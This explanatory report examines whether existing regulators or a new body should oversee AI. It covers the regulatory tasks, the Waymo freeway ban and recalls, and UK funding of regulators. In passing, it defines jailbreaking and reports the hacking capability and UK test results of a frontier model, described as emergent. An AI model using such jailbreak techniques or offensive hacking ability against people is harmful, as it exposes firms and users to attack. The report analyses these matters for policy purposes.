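# Dividing AI regulation between existing agencies and a new body for frontier capabilities

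## What are the tasks, and who could be given them?

AI regulation consists of the rules governments set for building, selling and using artificial intelligence, and the public bodies that apply them. Most of these bodies are older than the technology. A sector regulator oversees one industry or type of product, such as medicines, aviation or banking. A cross-sector regulator enforces one kind of rule, such as data protection or consumer protection, in every industry. One of these agencies can usually act already when a bank's software denies people loans because of their race, or when a driverless car hits a pedestrian. These are near-term harms, meaning harms that AI systems already cause in particular uses.

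General-purpose AI fits poorly into this arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls their emergent abilities powerful and unpredictable. Nobody designs these abilities into a model, and developers often discover them only by testing it or watching people use it.

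Where the frontier begins depends partly on how the law is drafted. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compare two thresholds in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A model between the two thresholds faces the heavier duties in the EU, unless its developer can rebut the presumption, but not in South Korea.

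Governments can upskill existing regulators, giving them the people, tools and training to deal with AI, or create a new body. Which is better depends a good deal on the task, and "regulating AI" includes at least eight different tasks.

### The tasks

- Writing rules. Statutes tend to state duties in general words. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general models to keep an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, and, as CeSIA's *National Governance*, a chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out, somebody still has to settle what is adequate and what would count as evidence of it.
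- Licensing or registering. Registration obliges a company to tell an agency that it, or its model, exists. A licence goes further, because the company may not proceed without permission.
- Testing. Specialists run the model on set tasks to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, preferably before release.
- Monitoring. An agency follows what happens after release, including whether the developer keeps to its own safety commitments.
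- Receiving incident reports. US agencies already do this for medical devices, autonomous vehicles and aviation near misses, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note. For a general-purpose system the hard part is deciding what counts as an incident.
- Investigating. An investigator with a legal right to internal documents is a very different thing from one that depends on public information and goodwill.
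- Punishing. This covers fines, orders to fix a product and orders to withdraw it.
- Coordinating. Someone passes findings between agencies and tries to stop them from issuing contradictory demands.

Testing a model requires engineers, computing power and access to the model, whereas fining companies requires lawyers and a statute that will withstand legal challenge. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), an early attempt to sort AI institutions by purpose, distinguished coordinators, analysts, policy developers and investigators, and left open whether the investigator should also have the power to reprimand. Combining roles saves the time that separate bodies would spend briefing one another, but Stix also thought a large institution might adapt more slowly than a network of small ones.

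Few countries have made anyone responsible for some of these tasks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Even where the law requires reporting, the scope of the duty can be unclear. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers.

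### One model in four places

The model layer is the stage where a company builds a general model, and the application layer is the stage where someone puts it to a particular use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The EU's AI Act divides these stages further. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, it gives separate duties to the provider of the model, the provider of the system and the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority.

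Suppose that a developer releases one general model in the United States. A software company uses it to build an application that drafts clinical notes for a hospital. If the application counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for it and receives reports of harm to patients. A bank uses the same model to help assess loan applications. Here the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is responsible for questions about discrimination and the reasons given to refused customers. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in language-model applications, also assigns the two cases different human reviewers: a clinician in the hospital and, in the bank, a credit officer who knows the rules on adverse decisions.

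When a carmaker builds the model into a driving system, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles crashes. This is the easy case for existing institutions because the main harm to outsiders is injury on the road, which that agency already exists to prevent. CeSIA contrasts self-driving cars in this way with frontier models, whose effects fall under many agencies.

Last, a criminal uses the model to break into a company's network. No regulated product or firm is involved. Police and cybersecurity agencies usually deal with the attack afterwards, and they may have nobody to prosecute if the attacker is anonymous or abroad.

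None of these agencies necessarily examines the model itself. The FDA deals with a notes application and the bank supervisor with a lender. Yet the model's capabilities are largely fixed in training, and every system built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues observe that these capabilities are not visible from any single application. A public body deals with the model directly only if the law gives it a mandate over the model layer or the developer agrees to give it access. A mandate is the set of subjects and powers that the law assigns to an agency. It differs from capacity, since an agency may have every legal power it needs over a hospital's AI but no employee who can test it. Curl and Rozenshtein list authority, expertise and budget as separate requirements for enforcement, and a rule can go unenforced if an agency lacks any of them.

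A gap is a risk that falls within no agency's mandate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in the EU. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may chain together systems from several companies using tools that the customer picked. Each system has a provider with duties under the AI Act, but the chain as a whole has no such provider. Gaps also arise when governments reuse old reporting rules. Under the sectoral regimes that Schwab and colleagues examined, a model failure may trigger no reporting duty, however serious its consequences, if it causes no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

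An overlap is a risk that falls within several regulators' mandates. For example, if users can jailbreak a model, meaning they can word a request so that it ignores its safeguards, the hospital, bank and transport regulators could each write a rule about that. The Substack writer oliritchie objects in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that regulators then solve one problem in several different ways, when a single regulator could direct the demand to the few companies able to fix it. Unclear definitions cause both gaps and overlaps. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that if nobody can say where the model ends and the system begins, some duties fall on the wrong company, some are imposed twice and some disappear.

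Some rules may work better at the application layer than at the model layer. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules become blunter the further upstream they apply. Detailed knowledge of virology can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who is asking and why, and a hospital or laboratory can find that out more easily than the model's developer can. Rules that bind only the application also have a drawback. An article in Fast Company Middle East compares them to food safety rules that apply only to restaurants, which may lead suppliers to relax their own checks because they expect the kitchen to inspect everything. Rules can also target the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for attaching frontier rules mainly to the large developers as businesses, rather than to particular models or uses.

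### When a present harm is also a frontier capability

The criminal in the example shows why the categories "near-term" and "frontier" overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model whose hacking skill is an emergent capability in the strict sense. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and the company had not trained the model on security tasks.

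*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of test. On expert-level exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and weakly protected systems, which many real firms have.

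This was both a near-term harm, because businesses with poor security were exposed at once, and a frontier risk, because the ability belonged to a leading developer's newest model and was still growing. No one could simply remove the ability, since defenders need it too. Anthropic sorted cyber uses into prohibited ones such as writing computer worms, "high risk dual use" such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual use such as finding vulnerabilities. It also limited access to vetted partners who would use the model to secure their software.

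Public bodies responded in different ways. The newsletter writer techieray reports that the European Commission relied on the cybersecurity duties of general-model providers, a response at the model layer, while the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement and Japan convened a task force for its financial sector. In Britain, one body tested the model and another, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises businesses on cyber defence.

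The two labels reflect the strength of the evidence as much as the type of danger. The evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks is now solid, while the evidence for some other frontier risks still comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because early action may be ineffective or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. An agency whose powers begin only once harm has occurred in its sector is, in effect, required by its statute to wait.

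### The institutional forms

Six arrangements recur in proposals and in practice. They differ mainly in who holds binding power over companies.

| Form | Who can compel AI companies | What is new | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators alone | Each agency, within its mandate | Staff and tools at most | Gaps between mandates remain |
| Existing regulators plus a coordinating unit | Still each agency | A unit that shares information and aligns guidance | It cannot overrule an agency that disagrees |
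| New office inside an existing department | The host department, through the office | AI staff who use the host's powers and administration | The host's older priorities shape the work |
| Standalone agency | The new agency | Its own statute, mandate and budget | Slow and costly to set up; disputed borders with older agencies |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | The industry body, under a government supervisor | Compulsory membership and industry funding | Members may bend the rules in their own favour |
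| Testing institute without powers | Nobody at the institute | Testers, with access by agreement | Companies can refuse, and nobody has to act on the results |

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, set out an early version of these options in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (June 2023). It considered three forms for a new authority: a standalone agency, an office in a department or agency such as Commerce or the Federal Trade Commission, and a unit in the Executive Office of the President. In all three, sector regulators kept their sector rules. The new authority would set common criteria for "high consequence" uses of AI, receive tools for review and send each to the right regulator. The group worried that two layers of review would lead one reviewer to rubber-stamp the other's work.

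It also identified two legal limits. A unit in the President's office could support agencies that regulate companies, but could not regulate companies itself. Because US law separates executive agencies from independent ones, neither kind could impose a common standard on the other. The second limit probably matters less now. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another.

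Staffing was a separate choice in the memo and applied to each of the forms. Permanent employees build up knowledge inside government but cost the most. Fellows on loan from companies and universities bring current expertise but also conflicts of interest, and they take their experience with them when they leave. Outside contractors cost even less but may not supply enough hours for difficult reviews. The fourth model was a federally funded research centre that would do the analysis for several agencies, which would share the cost.

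A large limitation of the 2023 memo as a guide to frontier models is that it was written for tools with a specific use, which a central office could examine and forward to the right specialist. The model in the four-part example has no single right specialist. The memo's list of institutions that could house such an office is still more useful than the job it proposed for them.

That list omitted self-regulatory organisations. Thomas defines the supervised kind as a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency. The US model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Securities brokers must belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Unlike a trade association's code, FINRA's rules have the force of law. Its staff examine members and can punish them, and a member who objects can appeal to the Commission and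 then to a federal court. The Commission can also add to or delete the rules. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The public majority is meant to limit regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the firms it oversees.

Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU and UK but not the United States or China. Eleven had an AI safety institute or something similar, and none of these institutes had enforcement powers. Separating testing from enforcement is a design choice. CeSIA describes the EU's AI Office, which can fine developers, as also serving as the EU's safety institute. Of the 144 bodies in the mapping, nine were dedicated AI regulators, and four in five of all the bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

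### Choosing task by task

The question of whether to "upskill or create" covers all eight tasks, and the answer may differ from task to task. Testing a general model for hacking ability requires scarce specialists, and the core result is the same whether the customer is a hospital or a bank, so repeating the test in a dozen agencies would mostly waste effort. Judging whether a clinical note is safe requires clinicians, whom a new AI body would have to recruit from scratch. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) reaches a similar view by looking at standards and certification. It suggests that one central regulator for everything may be impractical, because all sectors can share a fairness principle while the procedure for assessing it differs between healthcare and telecommunications.

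Incident reports are harder to assign. A bank that reports strange behaviour by its AI loan assistant may have set the assistant up badly, or may have found the first sign of a flaw in the model that affects every other user. The bank's supervisor is the natural recipient if the problem is the setup, but a poor one if the model is flawed, unless it can forward the report to another body.

Even frontier work can be split among several bodies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sketched a scheme in which accredited private evaluators test models and audit developers, an industry body investigates deficiencies and requires fixes, and a federal agency oversees the whole system. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, notes that a new agency would need a defined jurisdiction, so existing agencies would probably have to hand over some of their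 projects and responsibilities or agree on how to share them.

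## What can existing regulators already do about AI?

Existing agencies already have considerable power over AI. Most of the laws they enforce don't mention AI but still apply to it, because they govern an act, a product or a decision regardless of the tool used. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks US law whether a clerk or a neural network scored the applications.

### Old law and new software

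The US Federal Trade Commission probably has the widest reach, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. Workado advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the Commission alleged that it was 53% accurate on general text. In August 2025 the Commission finalised an order that bars Workado from making accuracy claims without evidence. Deception cases like this one concern what a company tells its customers, so a company may still sell a mediocre detector if it is honest about the accuracy.

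The Food and Drug Administration can block higher-risk medical devices before anyone uses them, because their makers generally need its authorisation to sell them. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2025 the agency authorised Clairity Breast, which uses AI to estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Because the definition depends on the maker's intent, a general chatbot whose developer disclaims medical use will usually fall outside it, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

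Discrimination law applies to a decision regardless of the technology used to make it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer that buys a screening tool from a vendor is still responsible for its hiring decisions.

Data protection authorities can act wherever a system handles personal data. In 2025, Italy's authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for processing data without a legal basis and failing to check users' ages. The data protection commissioner of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, already had the power to accredit certification bodies and used it in 2026 to set up third-party certification of AI systems. This was the most explicit scheme of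 its kind that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

Financial supervisors may have the most useful position, because they deal with the same firms year after year. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note that calls for annual cybersecurity reviews of outside AI providers by qualified external parties. Although the note is formally only guidance, a bank that ignores it risks its licence, so Schwab and colleagues report that it operates as hard law. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for the financial sector ask firms to tell the supervisor immediately, through their existing reporting channel, about an AI incident that could spread through the financial system. Firms face no penalty under the guidelines if they don't report.

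Schwab and colleagues argue that the regulator's relationship with firms matters more than the wording of such a document, because a supervised firm can expect questions about the guidance at its next meeting with the regulator. Their second example is Chile, where the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about using AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The evidence for this is one expert interview, so it shows that the mechanism can work outside finance but not how often it does.

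### Waymo on the freeway

A regulator that already licenses an activity can control where it expands, as a case from California shows. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it could charge the public for rides there, and received one in September 2021. Passenger service also requires authorisation from the state utilities commission (California DMV, 2021). The DMV permit determines where the cars may drive. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the department enlarged that area in November 2025, the same month Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways.

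The DMV then announced stricter rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Under these rules, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. For light vehicles, each phase lasts at least 50,000 miles. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe, and report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The DMV may limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather when public safety requires it. The law firm Covington (2026) adds that the DMV can demand information about risky behaviour, and that since July police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer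 has 72 hours to respond.

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks. According to the federal filing, one car entered a closed construction zone near Phoenix on April 11, cars did so five more times on April 19, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18 (Washington Times, 2026). Waymo's safety committee reviewed the incidents and restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the cause, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.

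In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. Such a recall requires the company to fix a defect, which for a robotaxi usually means updating its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise a construction zone. The updates started on June 16.

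It happened again in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another appeared to try to drive around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV responded on November 11 by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Its spokesman told KQED that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the new incidents followed restrictions and corrective measures from May.

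The order was fairly narrow. Waymo's cars continued to serve city streets, and the company said it would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The freeway ban lasts until Waymo convinces the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

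The federal recalls came about a week later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles. One recall was about closed freeway lanes, and the other was about cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that Waymo called both recalls voluntary and had not finished the fix for closed lanes.

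The two regulators had different powers over the same fault. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not license cars before they go on sale, and its main tool, the recall, becomes available only once a defect has appeared. A recall covers the whole country, which the DMV's order could not do. But Waymo had no fix to install when it filed the recall for closed lanes, and in the meantime the permit, not the recall, legally kept driverless cars off California's freeways. The DMV did not have to wait for a crash (Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) carries Waymo's statement that the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries). Without proving what was wrong with the software, it could name the hazard, withdraw permission for one type of road and leave Waymo to show that the cars were fit to return.

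A regulator with the power to stop an activity can't necessarily fix it. The DMV had already intervened in May, and Waymo had already updated its software in June. NHTSA has had a similar experience with Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. On November 6 it opened an inquiry into whether a December 2025 recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. It is easy to see that a car is on the wrong side of the cones, but much harder to judge whether the next version of the software will keep it out, and both agencies depend heavily on Waymo's evidence. Their ability to judge this depends partly on staff and skills, which a permit system does not provide.

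### Where these powers stop

Waymo was also unusually easy to regulate. It develops the driving system, holds the permits, runs the service and, according to NHTSA's June report, owns every vehicle the recall might affect. It was therefore always clear whom regulators should order to act and who could install the update.

In most countries, a developer needs no licence to train or release a general-purpose model, so regulators cannot control the model by restricting a licence. If a model used for a hospital's notes and a bank's loan decisions turns out to be faulty, the hospital's and bank's regulators can make them stop using it. They usually cannot order the developer to repair it, though losing customers may put pressure on the developer to do so.

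The FTC can still pursue the developer for false advertising, and a data protection authority can ask where it obtained its training data. In 2023, Italy's authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data protection concerns. But these powers concern what a company says and whose data it uses, so a developer could describe its model accurately, respect everyone's privacy and still release a system that is dangerously good at hacking. Some state laws, such as California's Senate Bill 53, do place duties on frontier developers, but they are new statutes written for that purpose.

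Frontier models may also give regulators less warning. To its credit, the DMV acted before anyone was hurt, but only after ten known incursions into roadworks in California alone. Such incidents are visible and can alert a regulator before serious harm occurs. An agency that waits for comparable warnings about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may get none before a disaster. Old statutes mostly don't mention AI, but that is mostly harmless, so the lack of warning seems a stronger objection to relying on existing powers.

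### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues gives some idea of how common these limits are. It covers nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer, so all of them have to govern models built elsewhere. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases, strategies and regulators' guidance for duties to assess systemic risks, duties to test models or verify claims about them, prohibitions and related monitoring, and duties to report serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. Language models helped extract most of the provisions, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

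The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Nearly four in five of the public bodies existed before they took on AI, and 29 of them still have no formal mandate for it.

Binding duties on model developers are even rarer. Of the 136 provisions on testing and verification that the researchers found, six are binding. Four of those six require an evaluation, and two of the four apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's Framework Act. (The paper's abstract attributes such a duty only to the EU, which does not match its detailed findings.) The only binding duties the researchers found for providers to report serious incidents are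 in EU law.

Britain is a good example of how much regulation can exist without imposing binding duties on the developer. It has 44 relevant provisions, more than anywhere else outside the EU except Australia, which has 45. Twelve are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Existing sector rules sometimes address the AI model itself. Schwab and colleagues counted 97 provisions in sectoral documents, of which four call for evaluating the general model, and none of those four is enforceable. Prohibitions also focus more on uses than on capabilities, with 90 aimed at a use of AI, 24 at a capability and 13 at a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. An agency could test for a capability before a model is released,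 but it can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

The study codes what documents require, not what happens in practice, so it probably understates the pressure on companies in places like Japan, where an interviewee said that firms read ministry guidance as "obey". The researchers chose the sample by hand, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which made the EU likely to score well. The study excludes the United States and China, so it cannot show whether governments that host frontier developers make more use of their position.

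### Is regulating uses a mistake?

Schwab and colleagues suggest that rules on applications are better understood as a distinct design than as a failure to impose duties on developers, because these governments may be governing a different layer for different reasons. Kenya can decide what its ministries buy, what its banks rely on and what its hospitals may do with a chatbot, but it cannot license a laboratory in San Francisco. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose work the paper discusses, goes further and argues that governing deployment is the practical task for such countries, since rules aimed at foreign frontier developers were always of little use.

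This argument is fairly persuasive for a country without a frontier developer. It is weaker for the United States, which could regulate the developers directly if it chose to. It also applies only to harms that occur through an organization a regulator supervises, such as a bank, hospital or ministry, so it doesn't cover an anonymous criminal using a capable model.

AI agents cause a further difficulty, because even a lawful use may involve too many parties, which *Regulating AI Agents* calls the "many-hands problem". Its opening example is a small shop that Anthropic's model Claude ran as an experiment. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses did not come from a single wrong output that an inspector could identify. In a commercial version, one company might supply the model, a second might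 build the shop software and a third might run it on its premises.

The EU's AI Act relies on the model's provider to pass information down this chain. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this disclosure is not enough, because each company sees only part of what the agent does and agents widen the existing differences in what each company knows. The paper also warns that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay intervention. Incident reports may not supply the missing information, since every reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found covers matters within a single organisation's control. None requires anyone to compare reports across models or deployments, so three regulators could each receive a report of the same fault and file it as a local problem.

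## What does it take to equip existing regulators?

An agency that has to check a company's evidence about its own software, as the regulators in the Waymo case did, needs specialists who understand the system, inspectors who know when to call them, testing equipment and a legal right to the information the tests require. It can pay for all of this alone or share some of it with other agencies. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, add that funding has to continue after a government announces its strategy, and that the people needed include lawyers, auditors and experts in the field concerned as well as engineers.

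Britain has made this approach its national policy, so it is the main case here.

### Five principles and £10 million

In March 2023 the UK government set out five principles for AI in a white paper, a policy statement that usually comes before legislation. Latham & Watkins' *The AI revolution* lists them as safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Each existing regulator would apply the principles in its own field. A financial regulator would work out what fairness means for a loan, and the medicines regulator would work out what safety means for a diagnostic tool. Ministers also proposed a central function to keep the regulators consistent and look for gaps and overlaps, according to a February 2024 record on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business.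 Parliament did not enact the principles, so regulators had to rely on powers they already held.

In February 2024, the UK government committed £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills and tools. It conceded that some regulators were "less prepared" than others, as PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise* (2024) reports. Ministers also asked the main regulators to publish plans for AI by the end of April. The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) collects plans from thirteen regulators, including the Bank of England and Ofqual, which oversees school exams. The government instructed each regulator to compare its current ability to deal with AI with what it thought it needed.

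£10 million split equally among those thirteen is about £770,000 each. Computing's *Government pledges more than £100m of AI funding* counts 90 regulators in the country, which would reduce the share to about £111,000. Ministers planned to allocate the money over two financial years, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament, so even the larger share is only about £385,000 a year. If we assume a specialist costs £100,000 a year with pension and overheads, which is probably low for a good machine-learning engineer, each of the thirteen could employ fewer than four people for two years, with nothing left for computing power or training.

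| Fund | Amount | Regulators sharing it | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 capacity fund | £10 million | 13 with published plans | £769,000 |
| 2024 capacity fund | £10 million | about 90 in the country | £111,000 |
| AI Capability Fund | £3.6 million | 19 asked for plans in 2026 | £189,000 |
| Regulators' Pioneer Fund | £8.9 million | 19 asked for plans in 2026 | £468,000 |

The shares only show scale, since nobody proposed to divide the money equally. The figures for the last two funds come from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from January of that year. The same report lists a budget of £240 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. That is about nineteen times the two regulators' funds combined. Regulators can also spend part of their ordinary budgets on AI, so the comparison is a bit unfair to the government,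 but it does show that ministers were more willing to fund the frontier body than to equip existing regulators.

In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge", particularly compared with the UK revenues of leading AI developers, according to WiredGov. Tech Monitor reports that the committee wanted a larger sum to be agreed with the regulators and suggested a one-off or recurring levy on industry to pay for some of it. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that the committee thought the sectoral approach was right but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack powers.

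Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, had argued after the white paper that most of the new money was going to research projects and industrial policy instead of to the stretched regulators who were supposed to carry out the plan. The February 2024 package fits his description, since £90 million of its roughly £100 million went to research and only £10 million to regulators.

Some of the later money had a different purpose. In September 2025 the government announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability so that they could help new products reach the market faster, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. Greenberg's *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption* describes it as money for piloting AI systems inside agencies such as the energy, aviation and nuclear regulators. An aviation regulator that uses AI to process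 applications faster may well be a better regulator, and its staff will learn something about the technology, but not necessarily how to find the fault in an airline's AI system. When budgets put both using AI and overseeing it under "AI capability", it is hard to tell how much a government spends on oversight.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Specialists are the expensive part of equipping a regulator, and British regulators differ greatly in how many they have. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) that Ofcom employed around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. At the assumed £100,000 a head, those 60 alone would cost £6 million a year, so the entire 2024 fund would have covered them for about twenty months.

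At the same hearing, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. She said this amounted to a 35% cut. The EHRC enforces the Equality Act, one of the main laws against biased hiring tools. Long before the hearing, it had warned that it would need more money to apply the white paper's principles, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond*.

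The gap between Ofcom and the EHRC exists because Ofcom collects fees from the industries it regulates, while the EHRC depends on a government grant. The science committee's levy would in effect have extended Ofcom's model to other regulators' AI work. But a cross-sector regulator like the EHRC has no obvious group of firms to bill, because it regulates nearly every employer in the country.

Regulators may also struggle to hire people with AI skills even when they have the money. The National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending, surveyed government bodies for a 2024 report on their use of AI, and 70% of respondents described skills as a barrier. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported a year later that about half of the digital and data jobs advertised in the civil service in 2024 had gone unfilled. Both findings concern departments that want to use AI, not regulators that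 have to inspect it. But regulators recruit from the same people as departments, and probably find it harder to attract them, since they offer public-sector pay for work on somebody else's product.

The government has shown that it can recruit technical staff when it tries. According to its January 2026 progress report, a dedicated recruitment team run by people from organisations such as X and Google DeepMind helped the AI Security Institute grow to more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. A small regulator can't run its own recruitment team, but it could use a shared one.

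### Training inspectors and buying tools

Most of a regulator's staff don't need to be AI specialists. A bank supervisor who cannot build a model can still learn to ask whether the bank tested its loan assistant on recent applicants, whether error rates differ between groups, and whether the supplier has replaced the underlying model since the test. This training mainly takes staff time. But inspectors who have learned the right questions may still be unable to judge the answers, so they may also need specialists to consult.

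The most visible testing tool in Britain is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision before wider release. The medicines regulator runs one called Airlock for AI in medical devices. Its second phase will include assistants that help doctors with notes and suggest diagnoses, much like the hospital application described earlier. The regulator sees how such products behave while the developer is still changing them, and so learns what to require of later ones.

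The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, runs a "Supercharged Sandbox" with the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the FCA, the sandbox gives firms high-performance computing, better datasets and AI tools, and the first group has finished the programme. A partnership like this spares the regulator from buying hardware. But the computing power goes to the firms, so it does not by itself let an inspector independently rerun a bank's test. The firms that volunteer are also unlikely to be the ones an inspector most needs to examine.

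The government is also trying to buy some testing ability from outside. Its January progress report lists a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory and an £11 million fund for new methods of AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether a system does what its maker claims. A regulator could then require a firm to pay an approved tester for a check. This costs the public little, but the regulator still needs someone who can recognise a bad test report.

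### The right to see the evidence

Giving inspectors a legal right to a firm's records can achieve a lot with very little public money. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told the February 2026 hearing that the Data (Use and Access) Act would let his office require technical reports and compel witnesses for the first time. A technical report particularly helps an agency short of engineers, because the firm must explain how its system works before the agency decides what to test.

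None of the three regulators at the hearing can refuse permission for a new AI product. Firms must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm confirmed that the office has "no veto as such". Breeze said Ofcom's powers apply to the deployment of AI within its sectors, and that chatbots and image generators had produced cases at the edge of its remit or outside it. More engineers would help Ofcom understand a product outside its remit but would not give it the legal power to regulate that product.

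Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* concludes from the hearing that regulators are constrained by capacity, not statutory power. This seems about right for discrimination and data protection, where the law already covers the conduct. It is less convincing as a general finding, because the three regulators were describing their own fields and regulators have an incentive to tell Parliament they need more money.

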